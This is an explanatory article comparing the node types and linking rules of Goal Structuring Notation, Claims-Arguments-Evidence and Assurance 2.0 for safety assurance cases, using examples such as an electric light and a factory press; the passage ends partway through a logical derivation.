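# Claims, Arguments and Evidence: The Nodes of Graphical Assurance Cases

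## What an assurance case is and how it is drawn

An assurance case is a reasoned argument, supported by evidence, that a system will behave as intended in a stated use and environment. Engineers write them for systems whose failure could hurt people, such as combat aircraft, nuclear protection systems and operating-system software. The definition follows the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), the reference document for one of the most common ways of drawing assurance cases. The standard comes from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British association of safety engineers, which extends the definition to services and whole organisations. A case is usually named after the property at stake, so an argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context is called a safety case, and an argument that it is secure is called a security case.

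The stated use and environment matter because a case that a lamp is safe in a dry hallway does not show that the same lamp is safe above a shower, even if every test report in the case is accurate.

The argument consists of claims, which are statements that are true or false. The top claim is the conclusion of the whole case. Other claims support it, further claims may support those, and the chain ends in evidence such as a test report or a fault analysis. The reader therefore sees the conclusion before the grounds for it, the reverse of how people often argue in prose.

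The company that builds or operates the system usually writes the case. Independent assessors review it, and a certification authority, a regulator or the customer decides whether to accept it. The Object Management Group's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2026), a software-industry standard for exchanging cases between tools, describes the case as a means of communication between supplier and acquirer and between operator and regulator. It also requires that the claims, arguments and evidence be auditable. Not all readers want the same document. BlackBerry QNX, which makes operating-system software, reports in *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* that it prepared one version in the format external auditors expect and another to convince its own safety engineers. The second was a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of linked probabilities in which an author can express doubt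 as a number.

### From prose to diagrams

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) dates the demand for an explicit argument to the 1970s. The "structured safety case" of that decade required developers to explain how a system's design and the checks and tests made during development together achieved safety. In the 1990s, engineers began to structure the explanation itself around claims supported by evidence.

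Prose can carry a good argument, but the reader has to work out which sentences are conclusions, which are premises, and which test report bears on which of them. In a long chapter, an author may cite a fault analysis once and rely on it in three other places. In a diagram, the author has to draw a line from each claim to whatever supports it, so a claim with nothing beneath it is easy to spot. SCSC's *What is the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)?* suggests that these lines may matter more than the boxes they connect.

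The *Tornado Safety Case Report* (2004), written for the British combat aircraft, is an example of this in practice. One of its annexes introduces the notation used in the annexes that follow. The aim was to show how large claims break down into smaller ones until evidence can support them, and to make the strategy, assumptions and context visible.

SCSC expects a diagram to help the people involved understand the case better and agree on it sooner. Its example is a machine with two protection systems, one built to safety integrity level 4, the most demanding, and the other to level 2. These levels grade how dependable a safety function has to be. A reader who sees the two levels side by side in the diagram may reasonably ask whether anyone has shown that they suit the hazards, and the author may then have to add a justification. This is a plausible way for a diagram to help, but an illustrative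 example cannot measure the benefit.

Diagrams also have drawbacks. They grow large for real systems, and SCSC provides a shaded triangle to mark where the argument continues on another sheet. They still need accompanying text, because a box has room for only a sentence or so, which is too little for the detailed reasons why one claim supports another.

### The notations and their history

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) began at the University of York in the early 1990s, in the ASAM-II project. Its designers drew on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's analysis of everyday arguments, including the "warrant" that justifies a step from grounds to conclusion, and on KAOS, a method for deriving software requirements from goals. Users in universities and industry worked out a common standard between 2007 and 2011, and version 1 appeared in November 2011. Version 2, in January 2018, made clarifications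 and small corrections. Version 3, in May 2021, reworked the notation for splitting a case into modules, added markers for attaching a separate argument about confidence, and introduced symbols for challenges to the case. Version 3 is the latest, according to *Goal structuring notation*, a guide from Adelard, a London consultancy that sells software for drawing cases.

Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) also comes from Adelard, and Bloomfield and Rushby likewise date it to the 1990s. CAE has four kinds of node. Claims, arguments and evidence make up the argument itself, and the fourth kind holds supporting information.

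Companies had difficulty exchanging assurance cases because two notations were in use, each with several tools. In response, the Object Management Group, an industry consortium, published version 1.0 of the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM) in January 2013. A metamodel specifies which kinds of element a model may contain and how they may connect. SACM lets software store assurance cases in a common form, whatever shapes are used to draw them. SCSC's *Relationship of GSN to SACM* sets out translations in both directions. SACM did not at first offer an alternative to GSN or CAE for drawing cases. *Metamodel-driven development of an assurance case notation* (Selviandro, 2021) notes that version 2.0, released in 2018, had no visual notation. The specification now includes one. The current formal version is 2.3, released in October 2023, and a beta of version 2.4 appeared in September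 2026.

Assurance 2.0 is the newest of these approaches. Robin Bloomfield, of Adelard and City, University of London, and John Rushby, of the research institute SRI International, proposed it in 2020. They responded to complaints that assurance is slow, costly and holds back innovation by making it more rigorous, a response they admit may be unexpected. Assurance 2.0 looks like CAE but restricts authors to five kinds of argument step. It also calls for stronger reasoning within each step and for authors to search for defeaters, which are recorded challenges to the case. Its tool, Clarissa/ASCE, extends Adelard's earlier software.

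### Matching the nodes

The table compares the three notations. The names and shapes for Assurance 2.0 follow *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024).

| What the node holds | GSN | CAE | Assurance 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statement that is true or false | Goal (rectangle) | Claim (oval) | Claim (oval) |
| Why the support is enough | Strategy (parallelogram), optional | Argument (rounded rectangle) | Argument node (rounded rectangle), of one of five kinds |
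| A reference to a test report or similar item | Solution (circle) | Evidence (rectangle) | Evidence node (rectangle) |
| The condition under which the subclaims suffice | No node of its own; nearest is an assumption attached to a strategy | No node of its own | Sideclaim (oval, placed to the side) |
| A statement accepted without support | Assumption (oval marked A) | No node of its own | Claim marked as an assumption |
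| Background and explanation | Context (box with rounded ends); justification (oval marked J) | "Other" (hexagon) | Mostly text held in the argument node |

A goal in GSN is the same as a claim in CAE, except for its shape. An oval is an ordinary claim in CAE but an assumption or a justification in GSN, so shape is a poor guide for anyone moving between the notations. The arrows also run in opposite directions, from a goal down to its support in GSN and from the support up to the claim in CAE.

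A strategy corresponds less closely to an argument node. In GSN the strategy is a description, and the author may leave it out. SCSC states explicitly that placing two subgoals beneath a goal means their truth is sufficient for the goal to be true, with or without a strategy in between. Adelard considers it good practice to include an argument node but accepts a direct link where the intended readers will find the step obvious. In Assurance 2.0 the argument node is central to every step and contains the written reasons that a reviewer has to judge.

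This difference is clearest at the bottom of the diagram. GSN's rules allow an arrow from a goal to a solution but not from a strategy to a solution, so evidence attaches directly to the claim. Assurance 2.0 puts an argument node between them, where the author explains why the evidence establishes the claim. CAE permits both arrangements, according to the Object Management Group's *Mappings from existing industrial notations for assurance cases*, a draft annex to SACM 2.4.

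A sideclaim and a GSN assumption often contain the same words. SCSC's example of an assumption, that all credible hazards have been identified, would make a typical sideclaim. But GSN defines an assumption as a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsubstantiated, whereas a sideclaim needs support like any other claim. An author who turns an assumption into a sideclaim must therefore support it, while the reverse translation removes that obligation.

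Context also matches poorly between GSN and CAE. A GSN context node limits the scope of the goal it is attached to and of the whole argument below that goal. The CAE hexagon may hold the same information, but it is not part of the logical argument. In the same annex, the Object Management Group acknowledges that GSN and SACM do not correspond one to one, but maintains that SACM can express everything in GSN.

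### An example: the electric light

Bloomfield and his co-authors use a deliberately small case to explain their notation. An electrician has installed a new light, and someone wants assurance that it works. The argument is that the light is OK because its bulb, its switch and its wiring are OK. Drawn in the manner of Assurance 2.0, the case looks roughly like this:

```
                    TOP CLAIM
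                 The light is OK
                        ^
                        |
                  ARGUMENT NODE  <-------  SIDECLAIM
                  Decomposition            Only the bulb, the switch
                   into parts              and the wiring need
                 ^      ^      ^           considering
                /       |       \
        SUBCLAIM    SUBCLAIM    SUBCLAIM
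        The bulb    The switch  The wiring
        is OK       is OK       is OK
```

The top claim is also the parent claim of the step beneath it, which is the claim the step is meant to establish. The argument node is what Assurance 2.0 calls a decomposition, which divides one claim into several that cover its parts. The subclaims are below the argument node, one for each part of the installation. The sideclaim, drawn to the side, is the claim that these parts are the only ones to consider. Together these nodes make up one argument step, or block.

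The drawing stops at the subclaims, but in a finished case each subclaim needs a subcase, a smaller argument that ends in evidence or in an assumption. For the wiring, the subcase might end in an evidence node that refers to the electrician's test certificate. The sideclaim needs a subcase too, because if the light also depends on a circuit breaker that nobody has checked, all three subclaims can be true while the room stays dark.

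Bloomfield and colleagues suppose that all these subcases succeed. A reviewer then only has to judge whether the text in the argument node gives a credible reason for dividing the claim in this way. If it does, the reviewer can accept the top claim. Bloomfield and colleagues leave out some steps for brevity, including the one that would define "OK", and that omission causes trouble once someone challenges the case.

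A GSN author would draw the same case with a rectangle (a goal) for the top claim, a parallelogram (a strategy) reading something like "argument over the parts of the light", and three more goals below. A hollow diamond under each of those three would show that its supporting argument is still to come. The author would have to choose between two ways of drawing the sideclaim. An oval marked A, attached to the strategy, would record it as an assumption that needs no support. A fourth goal beside the other three would keep the obligation to support it, but would not show that it is about whether the list is complete rather than about a part of the light.

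### What the drawing does not establish

Both drawings would look the same if the electrician had fitted a dead bulb. The opening part of SCSC's GSN standard includes this limit. A GSN diagram documents an argument that its author asserts, but the use of GSN "does not establish the truth of that argument". The standard also does not guarantee that an argument in correct GSN is sufficient for its top claim. The reader has to decide whether the grounds the author sets out are adequate.

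Version 3 of the GSN standard gave this warning more prominence. According to SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard* (2021), a summary of the changes, the new version emphasizes that GSN alone does not produce a good argument and that authors need a process of review and challenge around it. The new symbols for challenges serve the same purpose. In explaining them, the summary cites criticisms of bias in safety cases by Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006.

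## Claims and the nodes that qualify them

A claim node contains exactly one true-or-false statement, or proposition. In GSN, where claims are called goals, SCSC requires each goal to be a single sentence with a noun phrase that identifies what the claim is about and a verb phrase that attributes something to it. "System X can tolerate single component failures" meets this rule, whereas "Fault tree for hazard H1" only names a document, and GSN keeps noun phrases of that kind for solutions. A strategy usually opens with "Argument by" or "Argument across", so a reader can often tell from the grammar alone that text is in the wrong kind of node. Claims in Assurance 2.0 are much the same. *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes them as atomic propositions, in natural language, about the system and its environment.

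"Atomic" means one claim to a box. SCSC gives the example "the design accommodates common-cause and common-mode faults", which needs two goals. An author with good evidence about common-cause faults and none about common-mode faults could not accurately call the combined box either supported or unsupported. Two verb phrases in a box, or several noun phrases before one verb, are warning signs. The worst cases are what SCSC calls the "essay in the box", where an author summarizes the whole argument in one node and nobody can attach support to the separate claims inside it.

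A grammatical sentence can still be a poor claim. SCSC counts at least five readings of "System functional software requirements development is acceptably safe". It could refer, for example, to the requirements, the interface between system and software, or the work of developing the requirements. Words such as "appropriate", "normal" and "timely" need verifiable definitions. Using "all" or "every" may make a claim too strong. A claim such as "some hazards have been identified" is easy to support but nearly useless.

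A word that changes meaning between levels is harder to spot. A parent claim about "the software" may rest on subclaims that use the word only for application software. The case then contains no argument about the operating system, although every box appears to have support. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) report in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* that many of the arguments they have seen use words inconsistently in their claims.

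### Why "goal" can mislead

The sentence in a GSN goal node is an assertion about how things are, whereas in ordinary English and in requirements engineering a goal is something to bring about. GSN's designers borrowed ideas from requirements engineering, which probably explains the word. SCSC's running example is a fictional automated press in a factory. One goal node contains the claim that the hazard of the plunger trapping an operator's hands "is sufficiently mitigated", while a target for the press's designers would be "Reduce the risk of trapped hands".

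The difference between a target and a claim matters when a box has nothing beneath it. An unmet target means that engineers still have work to do on the press, whereas an unsupported claim means that the argument is unfinished. The guard may be missing, or it may already be in place and effective without anyone having shown it. SCSC's own guidance sometimes uses the older sense, as in its instruction to describe how a layer of goals "satisfies the parent goal". CAE and Assurance 2.0 avoid the confusion by calling the node a claim.

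Thinking in targets may also encourage an error that SCSC calls "jumping ahead". An author writes "Interlocks fitted to machinery" as the top claim when the case is meant to show that the risk from some hazard has gone down. (An interlock stops a machine when, for example, someone opens a guard.) The author then never argues that interlocks were the right measure or that they reduce the risk enough.

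### Wordings that test the definition

"System X is safe" fits the grammar but doesn't specify what System X is or what "safe" means. According to SCSC, a context node can identify System X by pointing to a design model, while "safe" can stay undefined in the top claim because the supporting argument is meant to argue what it means. In the press example, the top claim is that the press is acceptably safe to operate within a named plant. Context nodes refer to the press design, its operation and the plant, but none defines "acceptably safe". The reader has to infer the meaning from the nodes below, where the author addresses three hazards of trapped hands or upper body and claims compliance with three regulations and standards.

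This lets an author start work before everyone has agreed on a definition, but it also makes the first step of the argument hard to criticise. If the subclaims define "safe", they can hardly fail to establish it, and a reviewer who thinks hearing damage should count has no stated definition to appeal to. In Assurance 2.0, the author replaces the general claim with a more precise one in a separate step called a concretion, and justifies the replacement. A reviewer can then reject the definition without disputing the argument below it. For the electric light, a concretion might turn "the light is OK" into "the light comes on when someone presses the switch".

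A claim may also include a probability. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a probability of failure on demand below 10⁻⁴, meaning that a protection system fails, on average, on fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the occasions when it has to act. Such a claim is still either true or false, and the probability in it is separate from anyone's confidence in the claim. If an assessor is 95% confident that the failure probability is below 10⁻⁴, the 95% describes the assessor's opinion and is not part of the claim.

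This example shows why the two numbers should be kept separate. A system that fails on average exactly once in 10,000 demands just misses the claimed bound, but it still has about a 37% chance (0.9999^10,000) of completing 10,000 independent test demands without a failure. A failure-free run of that length therefore gives the claim only modest support. The same system would have about a 5% chance of completing 30,000 demands without a failure.

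Bloomfield and Rushby consider it particularly suitable to put the probability in the claim when the property is a matter of chance, as reliability is, or when the evidence is statistical. The argument then has to cite an accepted theory connecting the test results to the number. The exact wording also matters. One of SCSC's sample goals states that a hazardous failure rate "is 1E-5 per hour", or one per 100,000 hours. Read literally, that claim is false if the actual rate is ten times lower. The author presumably means "is no more than 1E-5 per hour".

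"The system is safe" is a claim about the system, whereas "the argument establishes that the system is safe" is a claim about the case. If the hazard analysis is unfinished, the first claim is unsupported, which in Assurance 2.0 means it has been shown neither true nor false, and the author has more work to do. The same gap makes the second claim false, because an incomplete argument does not establish its conclusion. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that, to the outside world, "unsupported" therefore amounts to "false" when the top claim has the second wording.

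The same distinction appears near the bottom of a case. The claim "No catastrophic single failures have been identified" describes the result of an analysis, and it remains true even if the analysts missed one. "The system has no catastrophic single failures" is a claim about the system, and an author who wants to make it has to argue for it from the first claim.

### Context, assumptions and justifications

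Few claims hold in all circumstances, so authors need somewhere to record definitions, conditions and reasons. GSN provides three types of node for this. The author places them beside a goal or strategy and connects them to it with a hollow-headed arrow. The examples in the table come from SCSC.

| Node | What the author writes in it | Example | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | A reference to a document, as a noun phrase, or a short explanation, as a sentence | "Press Design" | The goal or strategy beside it and the whole argument below |
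| Assumption | A sentence that the author takes to be true and does not support | "System X has no common mode failures" | The goal or strategy beside it and the whole argument below |
| Justification | A sentence giving the reason for a claim's inclusion or wording, or for the choice of strategy | "Domain Standard 123 permits SIL apportionment approach" | Only the goal or strategy beside it |

Context has a wide reach, so an author who explains near the top that "the contractors" are BTR Construction does not have to explain it again, and nothing further down may contradict it. Assumptions have the same reach, which makes them easier to overlook. If an author attaches "all operators have had training on this press" to the top claim, every subclaim about trapped hands depends on that assumption. This is true even on later sheets where the oval does not appear, since SCSC does not ask authors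 to restate it. Someone who reviews only a lower sheet has to go back up the diagram to find out what the author assumed.

A justification explains a claim without changing its meaning, so deleting it removes only explanation. An author who deletes an assumption is claiming more, because the claim no longer depends on a stated condition. An author who relies on the same justification in two places has to write it twice or draw a second link to it.

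The meaning of an assumption also depends on where it is attached. An assumption attached to a goal limits the circumstances in which the author asserts the claim. If it is attached to a strategy, the author takes it to be true when declaring that the subgoals are enough to support the parent goal.

Justifications can be wrong as well. In the table's example, a reviewer could find that Domain Standard 123 does not permit this way of dividing safety integrity levels between parts of a system. Core GSN has no way to put an argument underneath a justification. When SCSC translates GSN to SACM, the exchange format for assurance cases, it turns an assumption into an "assumed" claim and a justification into an "axiomatic" one. The Object Management Group defines an axiomatic claim as one that the author intentionally declares to be axiomatically true. The translation therefore gives the author's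 reason for a choice a firmer status than the author's assumption, which seems the wrong way round.

### Undeveloped claims and assumptions

An undeveloped claim and an assumption both have nothing beneath them, and SCSC's definitions of the two are easy to confuse. An undeveloped claim is "intentionally left undeveloped" by the author, while an assumption is left "intentionally unsubstantiated". They differ in what support the author still has to provide.

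One goal in the press example is the claim that the press will halt safely if someone tampers with its safety cage. The drawing has only a note under this goal that more explanation is needed. A hollow diamond there would mean that the argument is still missing. If the author put the same sentence in an oval marked A, it would be an assumption. No argument would follow, and the reader would have to accept the statement or object to it. SACM labels the first kind of claim "needsSupport" and the second "assumed".

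In Assurance 2.0 the distinction also affects whether the case is complete. Bloomfield and colleagues treat a claim with no subcase as unsupported, so the claims that depend on it do not count as true. If the author marks the same claim as an assumption, it counts as true and Bloomfield and Rushby consider the branch complete. An author under pressure could therefore complete a branch by marking a claim as an assumption instead of running a test. Assurance 2.0 partly guards against this by requiring a justification for each assumption. Core GSN does not require one, and its rules provide no link from an assumption to a justification. An author who wants to explain why an assumption is reasonable has to use accompanying text or the separate confidence markers introduced in version 3.

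### One statement about hazards, drawn three ways

The argument about the press goes through its hazards one at a time, so it works only if the list of hazards is complete. Suppose the list includes the three trapping hazards, but nobody has thought of a fourth hazard, in which a die (the shaped tool that forms the metal) shatters and throws fragments at the operator.

SCSC's examples deal with the completeness of a hazard list in different ways. One has a context node reading "All identified system hazards". Another has the assumption "All credible hazards have been identified", and a third has the goal "All relevant hazards are identified". Applied to the press, the choices look like this:

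```
 AS CONTEXT              AS AN ASSUMPTION           AS A CLAIM

 Strategy --> Hazard     Strategy --> A: All        Strategy
    |         log           |         credible       |     |
    v                       v         hazards        v     v
 Three hazard            Three hazard have been     Three  All credible hazards
 goals                   goals        identified    hazard have been identified

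goals         |

v

Report on the

hazard analysis
```

With the hazard log as context, a reviewer can ask which version of the log the author means and whether it belongs to this press. The reviewer can also compare the log with the goals to find any hazard that has no goal, which SCSC would call a problem of coverage. But the shattering die is not in the log, so none of these checks will find it. Even after someone thinks of it, the author can truthfully reply that the strategy was to address "all identified operating hazards" and that the argument does so. The reviewer then has to argue that addressing the identified hazards is not enough to make the press acceptably safe, but no node in the diagram states the premise that it is enough.

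GSN's grammar also allows an author to write the whole sentence "all credible hazards have been identified" in the context box. However, this sentence does not explain a term, and the reviewer cannot tell whether the author means it to be checked.

When the same sentence is written as an assumption, the case plainly depends on it. A reviewer who thinks of the die can point to the oval and call it false, and the strategy then loses its reason for treating three goals as enough. A reviewer may also object that the assumption is too large to accept without support. But the reviewer cannot inspect the grounds for it, because the case contains none. A reviewer who has no missing hazard in mind has little to work with, and the author has broken no rules of the notation.

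An author who makes a claim must supply grounds for it. Bloomfield and Rushby, who would draw this claim as a sideclaim, suggest evidence that the team used a well-accepted method of hazard analysis and applied it diligently. They also want the argument to consider hazards in combination. The reviewer of the press can then ask whether the method covers tool breakage, whether anyone who operates presses took part, and whether the analysis predates the latest design change. A reviewer who has never thought of a shattering die can ask all of these questions, and any of them might lead the reviewer to that hazard.

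Drawing the statement as a claim does not make it provable. Evidence of a diligent search does not show that the search missed nothing, and someone has to define "credible" before anyone can decide whether a shattering die counts. A claim also takes more effort to write and review than an assumption. For a machine that could do little harm, an author might reasonably leave the statement as an assumption, as long as the people accepting the case notice it.

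### The objection that context hides premises

Graydon (2014) finds the context version troubling in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context and Its Role in Assurance Argument Confidence*. In Graydon's example, a goal states that a control system is acceptably safe to operate, and a context node beside it reads "Control System Definition". The diagram would look the same whichever of three things the argument's writer meant. The writer may mean that the system in operation matches the document, which is a claim and could be false. The writer may only be identifying the system under discussion, which is neither true nor false. Or the writer may just be directing the reader to a document with further details, from which different readers will take different things.

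Graydon then discusses a published safety argument for an insulin pump by Richard Hawkins and colleagues. The argument covers five risks, including low blood sugar, electric shock and infection, and has a context node that refers to a list of credible hazards. No goal in the argument states that the list is complete. Hawkins and colleagues wrote that an omission might invalidate the safety claim, but they left the question of completeness to a separate argument about confidence. A premise of the safety argument was therefore in a context node, and a reader had to know this scheme to find the support for it.

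Graydon imagines two people dividing the review of a large case. The first thinks the context node only explains what "hazard list" refers to, and so sees nothing to check. The second, reviewing a lower part of the argument, reads the same node as a claim that the list is fit for its purpose and assumes the first reviewer has checked it. Neither checks, and the system may go into service with a serious hazard unaddressed. Graydon does not report a real review that failed this way or measure how often engineers read context nodes differently. The conflict between the definitions is better documented, because Graydon quotes them side by side.

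SCSC's rule is that authors should not use context for information meant to support the truth of a claim. The standard illustrates this with a claim that a system fails less than once in a million years. Attaching the system's fault tree to the claim as context is a mistake, because the fault tree is evidence and belongs in a solution. Attaching "System X has no common mode failures" as context is also a mistake, and SCSC would redraw it as an assumption. That makes the premise explicit but still leaves it unsupported.

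Graydon knew the rule, which was already in version 1 of the standard, but complained that other accounts of context conflict with it. The conflict remains in version 3, because a contextual statement is also described there as one that "makes an assertion in the argument structure".

Graydon's remedy is to use context nodes only to explain terms. Each would have the form "term: explanation", for example "routine use" followed by a reference to the pump's user guide and treatment guidelines. Readers should judge the argument as if the explanation replaced the term wherever it applies. An author may not give one term two explanations in the same place or explain a term circularly. Graydon's redrawn insulin pump case argues over "identified credible hazards", which a context node explains as those in the hazard log. A new goal claims that the log contains all credible hazards, so the reviewer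 has to understand the context node and check the goal.

This seems a clear improvement for the hazard example, but Graydon accepts that authors may have to reword nodes or attach several contexts where one was enough before. The new goal also appears alongside goals about individual risks, although it is a different kind of claim. An author could separate it by attaching it to the side, but Graydon notes that it would then apply to a whole area of the argument, which makes changes and reviews harder.

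The standards bodies have not settled on one interpretation of context nodes. In its translation to SACM, SCSC turns an explanatory context node into an axiomatic claim and a reference to a document into a pointer to that document. In draft text for SACM 2.4, the Object Management Group (OMG) classes every GSN context node as an artifact, its category for items such as documents. OMG's *Argument Context*, another draft for the same version, adopts Graydon's definition and most of the accompanying rules, but puts them in an informative part of the specification, which does not bind toolmakers. It also lets an author leave the explanation empty if the node refers to something else in the case. An author could therefore still write "hazard list", point to a file, and leave each reviewer to decide whether anyone is claiming that the list is complete.

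## How an argument step links subclaims to a parent claim

Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 80 miles per hour and an observer concludes that the driver is breaking the speed limit. The speed alone does not establish this, because the conclusion also relies on a rule, such as Britain's maximum limit of 70 on public roads. Toulmin, whose work influenced the designers of both CAE and GSN, called such a rule a warrant. The example comes from SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), which then adds that the vehicle is on a private road. The recorded speed and the rule are both correct, but the rule does not apply there, so the conclusion no longer follows.

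In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2015) looks for a counterpart in assurance cases to each of the six elements in Toulmin's account of argument. The pairs are as follows, with the speeding driver as the example.

| Toulmin's element | The speeding driver | Nearest counterpart in an assurance case |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The driver is breaking the speed limit | Claim |
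| Grounds | The vehicle is travelling at 80 mph | Evidence or subclaims |
| Warrant | No public road in Britain has a limit above 70 mph | The justification for the argument step |
| Backing | The traffic law that sets the limit | Extra material that adds confidence |
| Qualifier | "Almost certainly" | None in normal practice |
| Rebuttal | Unless the road is private | The opposite of an assumption |

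Toulmin analysed single argument steps. Later writers chained them, so that the claim of one step became the grounds of the next, and Rushby points out that such a chain, turned on its side, looks much like a CAE diagram. Rushby nevertheless considers Toulmin's influence on assurance cases unfortunate. Toulmin had in mind subjects such as ethics, where people may dispute the premises, and he gave up the separation between reasoning and subject matter that logic depends on. Engineers still disagree about whether a warrant has to guarantee the conclusion or only make it likely.

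In CAE the warrant is the text inside the argument node. Assurance 2.0 keeps it there but moves its conditions, such as "the road is public", into a sideclaim. In GSN the same content may be in two optional nodes, the strategy and a justification beside it. An author who omits both still makes an inference, but the diagram contains no warrant for a reviewer to examine.

### The links a GSN author may draw

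GSN represents support with a solid-headed arrow that SCSC calls SupportedBy. The arrow may join only four pairs of node types, which the table lists alongside the rules of Assurance 2.0.

| Upper node | Node beneath it | GSN | Assurance 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Claim | Yes | No |
| Claim | Strategy or argument node | Yes | Yes |
| Claim | Evidence | Yes | No |
| Strategy or argument node | Claim | Yes | Yes |
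| Strategy or argument node | Evidence | No | Yes |

SCSC also bans loops. A goal may have several parents and several children, but no path of arrows may lead from a goal back to itself. Without this rule, an author could argue that software is correct because it passed its tests, that the tests are trustworthy because the program that marks them is sound, and that this program is sound because its verdicts agree with the software. Every box would have something beneath it, but the argument would never reach evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby impose the same ban in Assurance 2.0 and note that it is easy to check. However, checking the arrows will not find a loop if the author has worded the same claim differently in two boxes.

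SCSC treats the arrows from a goal to its subgoals as one indivisible inference, even though they look like separate statements of support. In the example of the electric light, the three arrows together mean that a working bulb, switch and wiring are enough for a working light. No arrow has a meaning on its own, so the one to "the bulb is OK" does not mean that a good bulb provides a third of the support. A reviewer who accepts all three subgoals but doubts that they suffice therefore has no single arrow to challenge. SCSC's instruction is to insert a strategy and direct the challenge at it. Version 3 also has a small black square, the assurance claim point, with which an author can attach a separate argument for trusting an inference. The square belongs on the arrow above the strategy, because its meaning would be ambiguous on one of the arrows below.

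The strategy that the reviewer inserts adds nothing to the inference, which was already there. SCSC's test is that an author should be able to delete every strategy in a case without affecting the logical flow of the claims. A strategy should therefore not contain a premise. Suppose an author writes "Argument over the bulb, the switch and the wiring, which are the only parts that matter". Nobody can separately support the claim that these are the only parts that matter while it is inside a strategy. SCSC calls such strategies "load-bearing" and lists them among the common mistakes.

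To explain what a strategy is for, SCSC compares it to the note that a mathematician writes between two lines of working:

```
3xy³ + 2x²y² + 5xy = 17y      (Divide both sides by y)
3xy² + 2x²y  + 5x  = 17
```

The note describes what the author did, so the reader can check each term. But the step is valid only if y is not zero, which SCSC does not mention. If y is zero, the upper line becomes 0 = 0, which is true for every x, while the lower line is true only when x is 3.4. The comparison may fit GSN better than SCSC intended, because a GSN strategy can also describe a step accurately but omit the condition it depends on.

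Rushby objects to the freedom to leave out strategies because, if nobody writes the reasoning down, two readers may supply different reasons for the same arrows. Rushby's example is SCSC's introductory diagram, for the machine with two protection systems. There, the claim that the control system is acceptably safe rests directly on two subgoals. The first is that the developers have eliminated or sufficiently mitigated all the hazards they identified, and the second is that they have developed the software to safety integrity levels that suit its hazards.

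Rushby found a gap between these two subgoals when he rewrote the diagram as text, with a place for a justification at every step. The diagram broke no rule of GSN, but it does not show whether the software is a source of the hazards or controls them. Rushby's repair assumes that it controls them. The top claim then rests only on claims about the hazards: the developers have eliminated one, the second has a probability below one in a million per year, and the third below one in a thousand per year. The claims about software move further down the argument, where they become assumptions of the fault-tree analyses that produce those probabilities.

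### Two strategies under one goal

In SCSC's argument about the factory press, two strategies are attached to the top goal. One covers three goals about hazards, and the other covers three goals about compliance. SCSC states that the top goal needs both lines of argument, though a reader could easily take them for independent arguments, either of which would be enough if the other failed.

The rule predates version 3 of the standard, since Rushby quotes it from an earlier version. It follows from what a strategy is. If strategies only describe the argument, deleting both must leave its meaning unchanged. The deletion leaves one goal with six subgoals, which the author asserts are together sufficient. If two strategies could mean "either of these will do", deleting them would change the argument by turning an "or" into an "and".

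An author who cannot show that the press complies with one of the regulations has therefore not supported the top goal, even if every hazard is under control. This strictness may well be right for a press, but in other cases an author may want to add a second line of argument in case reviewers reject the first. Core GSN has no symbol for this. SCSC provides a symbol for alternatives in an extension for reusable argument patterns, but there it marks a choice for whoever fills in the pattern.

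Rushby interprets the two strategies as an abbreviation from which the author has dropped two intermediate goals. Applied to the press, that gives the version on the right:

```
     AS SCSC DRAWS IT                  WITH THE GOALS RESTORED

   Press is acceptably safe            Press is acceptably safe
       /            \                      /            \
  Strategy:      Strategy:            Goal: all      Goal: press
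  address        show                 operating      complies with
  operating      compliance           hazards are    all applicable
  hazards        with standards       mitigated      standards
    / | \           / | \               / | \           / | \
   3 goals         3 goals             3 goals         3 goals
```

Rushby would prefer authors to draw the missing goals, or SCSC to specify exactly how readers should fill them in. Drawing them adds two claims, each of which must be true in its own right. It also isolates a question that is hard to see in the version on the left, namely why controlled hazards and compliance together should amount to acceptable safety.

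Assurance 2.0 also joins subclaims with "and". In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) discuss a claim that some software contains no unreachable code, with one subclaim based on testing and another on static analysis, which examines a program without running it. They accept the parent claim only when both subclaims are sound, because each removes different concerns, though some people regard such a pair as alternatives. They do allow "or" in a decomposition, chiefly for refuting a claim.

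### The written reason and the sideclaim

Assurance 2.0 does not allow the direct links that trouble Rushby. Claims can be linked to each other only through an argument node, and every argument node needs a written justification. The justification is usually a narrative in ordinary language, which may refer to a calculation, a proof or a body of technical knowledge kept elsewhere.

Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the need for a justification with an example by Michael Holloway of NASA. A teenager called Jon wants a lift to a game from his friend Tim, and Jon's father asks for an assurance case that Tim is a safe driver. The case has four main topics: Tim meets the legal requirements for driving, has not had an accident, has a reputation for driving safely, and has nothing going on that might make his driving worse than usual. The father could accept all four and still wonder whether they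 are the most important topics and whether they are enough. Holloway's version includes some material on these questions in the argument itself. Bloomfield and Rushby would leave them to specialists in young men's driving and cite the specialists' work in the justification.

The conditions for a justification to hold go into the sideclaim. In their 2020 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby build one up from a step about software testing. The parent claim is that the test process is sound. The first draft has three subclaims:

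- the test oracle, which judges whether each outcome is correct, is sound;
- the test procedure is sound;
- the software under test is the actual software.

At this stage they say only that the subclaims "lead to" the parent claim. They then add a sideclaim that these three conditions are the only threats to the soundness of the process. Someone now has to support the sideclaim with work resembling a hazard analysis, which might uncover another threat, such as test cases that look nothing like real use.

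Bloomfield and Rushby express the relationship in logical form, where "subclaims" stands for all the subclaims together:

```
sideclaim implies (subclaims imply parent claim)
```

This is equivalent to a simpler formula:

```
(sideclaim AND subclaims) implies parent claim
```

To see why, note that "A implies B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so it means the same as "NOT A, OR B". Replacing each "implies" in this way gives:

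```
sideclaim implies (subclaims imply parent)
  =  NOT sideclaim  OR  (NOT subclaims  OR  parent)
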